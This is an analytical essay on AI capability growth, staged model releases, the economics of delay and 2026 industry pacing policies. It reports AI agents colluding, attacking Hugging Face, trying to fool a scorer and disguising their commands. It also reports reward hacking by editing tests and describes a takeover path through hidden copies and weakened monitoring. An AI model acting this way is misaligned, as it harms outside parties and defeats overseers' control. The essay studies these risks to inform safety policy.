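Yudkowsky expects sharp gains in capability. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Christiano expects gradual improvement, with developers continuing to train systems as they become more capable and never having to make one drastic leap. Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected.

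Much of the evidence comes from METR's measurements of time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

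Steady progress can still surprise people if it is fast. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By November, models had already reached a working week, or about 40 hours.

The measurements are also too imprecise to rule out jumps between individual models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, from the following February. The 50 per cent horizon rose from about 4.9 hours to 12, a factor of 2.4, whereas a doubling time of four months predicts a factor of about 1.5. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, at 2.7 to 10.4 hours and 5.3 to 60.6 hours. For tasks that the models could complete 80 per cent of the time, the horizon rose only from about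 49 minutes to 70, a factor of 1.4. Whether the change looks like a large jump or ordinary progress therefore depends on how reliable a model has to be.

How smooth the curve looks also depends on its scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If underlying ability improved at a constant rate, the time horizon would rise quickly between two and 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

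Progress on broader measures has sped up, without an obvious break. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. In late 2025, it estimated that the best models had been improving nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar change in Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores. METR thought that AI probably drove much of this acceleration but had no decisive evidence. If AI does speed up its own development, models released at the same interval will improve by a larger step each time.

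Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend has therefore been shown mainly for tasks whose answers a program can check. It doesn't show how fast models are improving at judgement or how they will behave when nobody is checking.

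### How steady improvement can produce sudden failures

Some failures happen only if the AI system gets many steps right. For example, an attack on a company's computers might take 20 steps, and a single mistake would end it.

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A test of single steps would show a modest improvement in the success rate, from 80 to 99 per cent, even though the whole attack had gone from nearly impossible to likely.

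A model's own choices can make the change more abrupt. If a model attacked only when it had at least a one-in-three chance of success, its developer would see no attacks when its success rate per step was 90 per cent, and might see one at every opportunity when the rate reached 95 per cent. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower can work out when stealing becomes worthwhile. If the lender started with ten dollars and made each loan ten times larger than the last, the ninth would be a billion dollars, and a patient thief would repay the first eight loans and steal the ninth.

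But many thieves are impatient or misjudge their chances, and AI systems may be too. A comment under *Irretrievability* quotes the AI researcher Sam Marks, who suggests that AI systems may start behaving deceptively before they are good at it. Their clumsy attempts would give developers something to study. Developers are more likely to see such attempts if they run many copies of a model, since a copy that attacks too early can reveal what the others might do later.

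An average can hide a jump as well. If an index combines 100 skills and a model's success rate at one of them, such as altering its own records, rises from 10 to 90 per cent between two releases, the index rises by only 0.8 points. Developers could track dangerous skills separately and use success rates on single steps to predict when a whole attack will become feasible, but they first have to know which skills and steps matter. *AGI Ruin* similarly argues that deliberately producing future problems in the laboratory helps only if researchers foresee all the important ones, manage to produce them early, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

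Robert Trager's advice to make frequent releases with minor changes helps here, because a small step is less likely to carry a system across several thresholds at once and makes a new fault easier to trace to a particular change. But smaller steps don't help much if lessons arrive slowly. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 5.7 during a nine-month feedback lag, whether that growth is spread over four releases or 40. Trager also told Nolan that it was strange for OpenAI to rely less on theory, since it makes sense to use every available tool. Theory is particularly valuable for failures too harmful to learn from by letting them happen.

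### The Hugging Face incident as a warning shot

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to alert people to a danger but small enough to recover from. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably the clearest so far. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, compared it in August with the worst publicly known cases of reward hacking from six months earlier. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In those cases, a single agent typically edited the tests it had to pass or opened a file of answers.

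In July, by contrast, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. On the main message board the investigators studied, agents left more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents could already work out the answers to their tests, but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Most of the attackers were looking for information to help them fool the scorer. Some agents gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the group. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while running another.

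Cotra wrote that, measured from the earlier cases, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden, unauthorised group of copies running inside an AI company. She expected the best agents to be capable of this first step within about six months. The group might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled further AI development.

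The comparison is an expert's impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Part of the change may also have come from OpenAI running many agents at once, because a single agent has no others to cooperate with, however capable it is. Even so, the case is strong evidence that the kind of failure can change quickly while measured ability grows smoothly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have roughly tripled in those six months, and nobody could have predicted from that growth alone that agents would start forming teams and falsifying records.

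The incident also partly supports Christiano's side of the argument. The agents behaved dangerously while people could still stop them, and OpenAI and the investigators could study what happened. Cotra pointed out that the agents had not tried very hard to hide from people, because they were concentrating on the scorer. She was not sure that people would get another warning as clear, since future agents might hide their actions better and companies might fix the visible problems without removing the cause.

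The chance of a warning depends on how common recoverable failures are compared with unrecoverable ones. If a fault causes ten recoverable failures for every unrecoverable one, the first failure has a 91 per cent chance of being recoverable. If agents learn to avoid or conceal nine out of ten recoverable failures, people will notice only one for every unrecoverable failure, and the chance of a warning falls to 50 per cent. In the meantime, people would see fewer incidents and could easily mistake this for an improvement in safety.

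### Harm before release

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing and internal use, so OpenAI could not have prevented the attack by refusing to release them. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) had warned that an advanced AI system might escape or cause damage while its developer is still training or testing it. Under the usual approach to product safety, a company builds a product, tests it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. This is reasonable for cars, because a faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on a public road.

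Korzekwa's other objection is that tests of a finished system may not show how it will behave after release. In one example, a researcher simulating evolution tested each mutant in a separate environment and tried to remove every one that replicated faster than its parent. The simulated organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating in it. They could do this without intelligence because the test always looked the same. Korzekwa still thinks that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside other rules, especially while regulators are learning.

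If harm can occur before release, the survival calculation has to include systems that never reach the public. Suppose that for each of the 50 released models, a company uses another only internally, and that it carries the same 1 per cent risk. The chance of surviving all 100 is then about 37 per cent. An internal model may be safer than a released one, because fewer people can misuse it and the company can switch it off immediately. It may instead be more dangerous if the company gives it fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems.

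Internal deployment can also turn a series of small steps into a large one for everybody else if the company doesn't release every model. A delay alone doesn't have this effect. If a company uses each model for six months before releasing it, the public sees the same steps as the staff, only later. But suppose the company finishes a new model every two months and the doubling time is 3.6 months, so that each model has a time horizon about 1.5 times as long as the last. If it keeps two models to itself and releases the third, its staff see three increases of about 1.5 times, while the public sees a single increase of about 3.2 times. The change was even more abrupt for Hugging Face, which encountered a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

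Outsiders can't easily tell how large the next step will be. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave other people unable to check METR's reasoning or prepare for what Anthropic is about to release.

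## How large and how fast each release should be

A developer that cannot predict how a new model will fail can still decide how many people use it first and how long to wait before giving it to more. A small, slow release limits the damage from a fault, but it produces less evidence and keeps the model from people who would benefit from it.

### What a small release can reveal

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and a new version has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If the developer gives the new version to a random 1 per cent of users, the fault will occur about once a day. The chance of at least one case within three days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. The fault would occur about three times in those three days, compared with about 300 times at full release.

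The saving depends on how long developers take to react. At full release, the first case would appear after about 15 minutes on average, and a developer that recognised it and rolled back immediately would also see only a case or two. A small release helps because developers are rarely that quick. OpenAI, for example, took about two days to realise that its GPT-4o update was flattering people.

To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting a fault that occurs once in N conversations, a developer needs about 3N conversations. With three days at each stage, the calculation gives:

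| Share of users | Conversations in three days | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of occurring |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 100% | 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A developer that skipped the middle stage would have only a 26 per cent chance of encountering a one-in-a-million fault before full release. If missed, the fault would cause about 30 cases in three days of full release. With the middle stage, it would probably cause about three. Most users wait six days under the whole schedule, which is a minor drawback for most products.

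A fault also has to be noticeable. If users report only one case in ten, the 1 per cent stage has to last 30 days instead of three to have the same chance of producing a report. If they like the fault, as many people like flattery, they may never report it. A harm that takes six months to develop won't appear in three days, however many users have the model, and one spread thinly enough may take 16 million person-years to detect. Other failures happen only when many copies of a model work together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, so a trial with a few separate copies would miss them.

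A small random release is also weak protection against misuse. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users would use a new model to attack other people's computers. A random 1 per cent of users would include about ten of them, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of including none. If one skilled attacker can do most of the damage, releasing the model to 1 per cent of users instead of all of them hardly helps. The developer has to choose the early users instead, for example by starting with people who defend computer networks. But people chosen for their good conduct reveal little about how others will misuse the model.

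### Evidence that comes from waiting

Economists have worked out when to hold back a risky project and learn more first. The classic analysis is Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers developing a natural area that nobody could later restore.

Suppose a dam has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 30 units more than the valley it would flood, and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 20 units less. Building it now gains 10 units on average (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20). If a survey will reveal next year which is true, the authorities can wait and build only if the dam is worth more than the valley, which gains 18 units on average (0.6 × 30). Keeping the option open is therefore worth 8 units. If a year's delay loses less than that, waiting is better, and an official who looked only at the average gain from building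 now would build too soon.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster, and some industries that adopt it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as disaster looks less likely. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose from being locked in.

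In both models, evidence arrives while people wait. Gans instead assumes that only adoption can reveal harm, and he gets a different answer. His model has two periods, and in each a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses chooses how widely society adopts AI. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm and half adoption has an even chance.

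Let the benefit b be 1 and the damage d be 4. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ, the probability that it is harmful, were below 25 per cent. Suppose μ is 27 per cent. Full adoption then loses 0.08 units on average in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the planner abandons it. If it is harmless, which has a probability of 73 per cent, it brings 1 unit in the second period. Without discounting later gains, the expected total is −0.08 + 0.73, or 0.65 units. A planner who expects AI to do slightly more harm than good should therefore still adopt it fully to find out whether it is harmful.

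If society can't reduce adoption later, full adoption at the same odds loses 0.16 units over the two periods. The planner's best choice is to adopt AI to about 45 per cent of its full extent, which gives some chance of discovering harm and leaves more than half of possible adoption undecided. The average gain is then only 0.08 units.

Gans also analyzes "lab learning", in which evidence comes with time. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period under his assumptions, with the same benefit and damage and a laboratory that has a 50% chance of finding a harm in that period if there is one.

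| How the planner learns | Can society reverse adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 67% | 45% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

How much AI a planner should adopt therefore depends mostly on where the evidence comes from. At a 27 per cent chance of harm, a planner who can reverse course adopts AI fully if the danger can be discovered only through use, but waits if it can be discovered in a laboratory. Irreversibility limits how much adoption the planner should risk in order to learn.

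Gans's case for speed also depends heavily on how well use reveals harm. If full adoption had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a real harm in the first period, as might be true of leaded petrol, seeing no harm in that period would lower the estimated risk only from 27 to just under 25 per cent. The planner would lose 0.08 units and learn almost nothing. The argument for fast release is therefore weakest for slow, diffuse harms, although laboratories are bad at finding those too.

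Gans adds that investment in limiting damage partly replaces learning. In the example, knowing the truth before the second period is worth 0.81 units more than adopting AI blindly. If better defences halve the damage, the advantage falls to 0.27. Stronger cybersecurity or a better safety net for displaced workers would make AI safer to adopt but give society less reason to hurry in order to learn. Gans also favours public funding for less popular kinds of AI, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant kind proves harmful.

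### A budget for risky trials

The economic models set one level of adoption for a whole period. In 2016, Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári introduced conservative bandits, a method that recalculates at each trial how much a learner can risk. They had in mind a company that wants to try new strategies without letting its revenue fall far below what its old strategy would have earned.

The learner has a baseline option and a permitted shortfall, α. At every point, its total reward must, with high probability, be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline alone would have given. Before trying another option, the learner assumes the lowest reward consistent with the evidence. If its total would still meet this minimum, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline again, which increases its margin above the minimum.

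Take option A, worth 0.6, as the baseline and set α at 10 per cent. The learner has never tried option B, so B might be worth nothing. After n rounds of A it can try B only if

0.6n ≥ 0.9 × 0.6 × (n + 1)

which means nine rounds of A first. Once results from B rule out the lowest values, the trials can come closer together. The price of this protection is slower learning. Halving the permitted shortfall roughly doubles the extra regret that the rule causes.

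To use such a rule, an AI developer would need a safe baseline. The previous model can serve as one if it stays in service and people know how well it performs, though it may become less safe as attackers find ways around its safeguards. The developer would also need to know how large a loss could be. If a single trial could lose 60 units, the learner would need about 1,000 rounds of A before its first trial, and if the loss had no limit, the rule would never allow one.

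Nobody can confidently state the worst possible loss from a new AI model. A developer can reduce that loss by restricting what the model can do, for instance by denying it internet access or the ability to spend money. Those restrictions may matter more than the number of users, because a single agent with wide access can do more damage than a chatbot that gives recipes to a million people.

### Patients, users and bystanders

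Drug companies also test new products on people in stages. In the United States, they typically give a drug to 20 to 100 people in the first phase of trials, up to several hundred in the second and as many as 3,000 in the third. According to the Food and Drug Administration, about 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, but only about a third of those in the second go on to the third. Many drugs that looked promising in the laboratory therefore never reach the largest trials.

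A small trial can still go too fast. In March 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at intervals of about ten minutes. All six had received it before anyone realised it was dangerous, and all became critically ill with organ failure, though they survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first dose, probably only one man would have been injured. European regulators later advised researchers to give a new high-risk drug to one person first and wait before treating the next.

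Medical researchers also have duties that AI developers mostly don't. They need evidence from laboratory and animal studies before the first human dose, and approval from an ethics committee independent of the sponsor. They must also tell participants about the risks, get their consent and let them leave. A chatbot user may have clicked to accept the terms of service, but probably doesn't know which version of the model is answering or what the developer hopes to learn from the conversation. Critics of gradual release therefore object that it uses the public as test subjects.

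One reply is that people choose to use chatbots, know that chatbots make mistakes and get something useful in return, whereas a trial participant may get a placebo. All complex products also have some faults that appear only in use. This reply works reasonably well for an adult who asks a chatbot to improve a letter. It is much weaker for someone in a mental health crisis, and it doesn't apply to people who never used the product. For example, Hugging Face and the Australian agency that runs Medicare had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

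The philosopher Ibo van de Poel gave a better reply in his 2016 paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He accepts that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, and that it is often impossible to ask everyone affected for consent. He proposes conditions for such experiments, including that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, that those in charge contain the harm, scale up deliberately and can stop, and that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment. A careful developer could meet most of these conditions on its own, but the approval has to come from someone else.

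### The turn towards pacing in 2026

For years AI developers mostly discussed how to stage the release of finished models, but in 2026 they began to discuss slowing development itself. The Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted countries and companies to be able to slow or pause AI development if necessary, a position close to Arrow and Fisher's argument. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

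By August OpenAI had paused some of its own training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's increased concern to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework.

Anthropic's chief executive made the fullest case for going slower in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

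Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to align agents. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability.

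In terms of Gans's model, Amodei is saying that developers can now gather evidence over time without wider adoption. They have models that misbehave in informative ways, and they haven't finished learning from them. That undermines one of the main reasons for releasing the next model quickly. But if the models of 2023 were too weak for developers to learn much from them about those of 2026, developers may learn similarly little from today's models about those of 2029. How much they can learn depends on whether the failures that matter most have already begun to appear. Deception, cheating and cyberattacks have, which supports Amodei, but nobody can be sure that no other serious kinds of failure are still to come.

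Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. He argues that developers' choices change the chance of disaster, so building AI is unlike rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. This is a fair correction to any survival calculation that gives every release the same risk, but it doesn't establish that the risk is falling.

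### Waiting periods

One of Amodei's principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a frontier model and using it to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said this wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

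The two best-documented delays at OpenAI suggest that 14 days is too short. OpenAI began stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face attack 54 days after its staff first noticed related behaviour, and it took up to 54 days to detect the Medicare breach. A 60-day wait would have just covered both delays. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 54 days, 14 days would be enough to find 23 per cent of such problems, 60 days would be enough for 67 per cent, and 90 days for 81 per cent. Two cases are a poor basis for an average, though, and a wait helps only if people spend it looking for problems.

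Waiting also sets the company back. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 9 per cent in 14 days and by roughly 45 to 75 per cent in 60 to 90 days. A waiting period would set the company back by less than this, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. It also wouldn't restrict other uses of the new model, so the speed limit alone would not protect customers or outsiders from a faulty one.

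A fixed wait ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything, so an alternative is to make the next step conditional on safety. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei considered slowing AI either by limiting the computing power available for AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggested that Congress could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. Conservative bandits work in a similar way, as the learner can take a risk only when it has built up enough allowance, but with AI it is hard to decide what evidence should count.

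### What Anthropic delayed

News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson's article describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a paused release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a delay to training. The confusion arose because Amodei's November essay describes three separate delays.

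| What Anthropic delayed | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of its model weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until the safeguards improve | Its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

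The six-week delay therefore applies to pretraining. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company's current models stay available and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work.

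Delaying a release limits misuse by customers, but it doesn't prevent the harm a model can do before release. Restricting internal use limits that harm. Postponing pretraining does nothing about existing models, but it gives researchers more time to learn from them before a stronger one arrives. This last delay follows most directly from Amodei's September argument.

### Safety cases before training

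In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI's main proposal is that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

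According to a Chinese news report (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*), the document must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

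This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what Miles Brundage feared in 2025. But the reviewers all work for the company. The automatic pause would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since staff responded to the June alert. The written dissent might have helped more if its author had known what another team saw in May.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended these controls to three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached it. During research, staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. At the rate Hugging Face recorded, agents would take about three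 more actions in that time. OpenAI can now stop a model much faster, but in the summer it lost far more time deciding that it had to stop.

### Self-serving or too weak

Some critics suspect that companies ask for safety rules that benefit them. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of this kind of regulatory capture. A company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market can afford mandatory outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the November essay. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives little sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

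On the other hand, a waiting period for models that advance the frontier hurts the leading companies most, because their rivals can use the time to catch up. Amodei calls a six-week wait very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also opposes weakening liability, so a company that followed every safety rule could still have to pay for harm it caused carelessly. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for that.

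Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the position on liability but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz objects that a company must race towards superintelligence to lead in this way, which encourages others to race too. He also doubts the underlying assumption that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small.

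This criticism has some force because the delay is small. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled. At that pace, work that once took 12 months takes six, or about seven and a half with a six-week delay, so Anthropic would still be moving much faster than it did in 2025. Amodei does not claim otherwise, and he considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

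If fear of competitors limits how long one company will wait, a longer delay requires an agreement between companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports both collective action by the leading companies and government measures to change their incentives. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and an agreement to delay AI releases could look much like an agreement to restrict supply.

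At the end of November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each of a series of thresholds. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what a company must do to pass.

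Companies would also need a common measure of progress. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rivals to adopt perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, predicting the next piece of text is as hard for the model as choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Companies can compare their models this way if they use the same text and count it in the same units.

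However, perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a model could become much better at breaking into computers without a noticeable change in its score. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far more capable as an agent without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI would therefore use other tests alongside perplexity, and its rivals would have to agree on those too.
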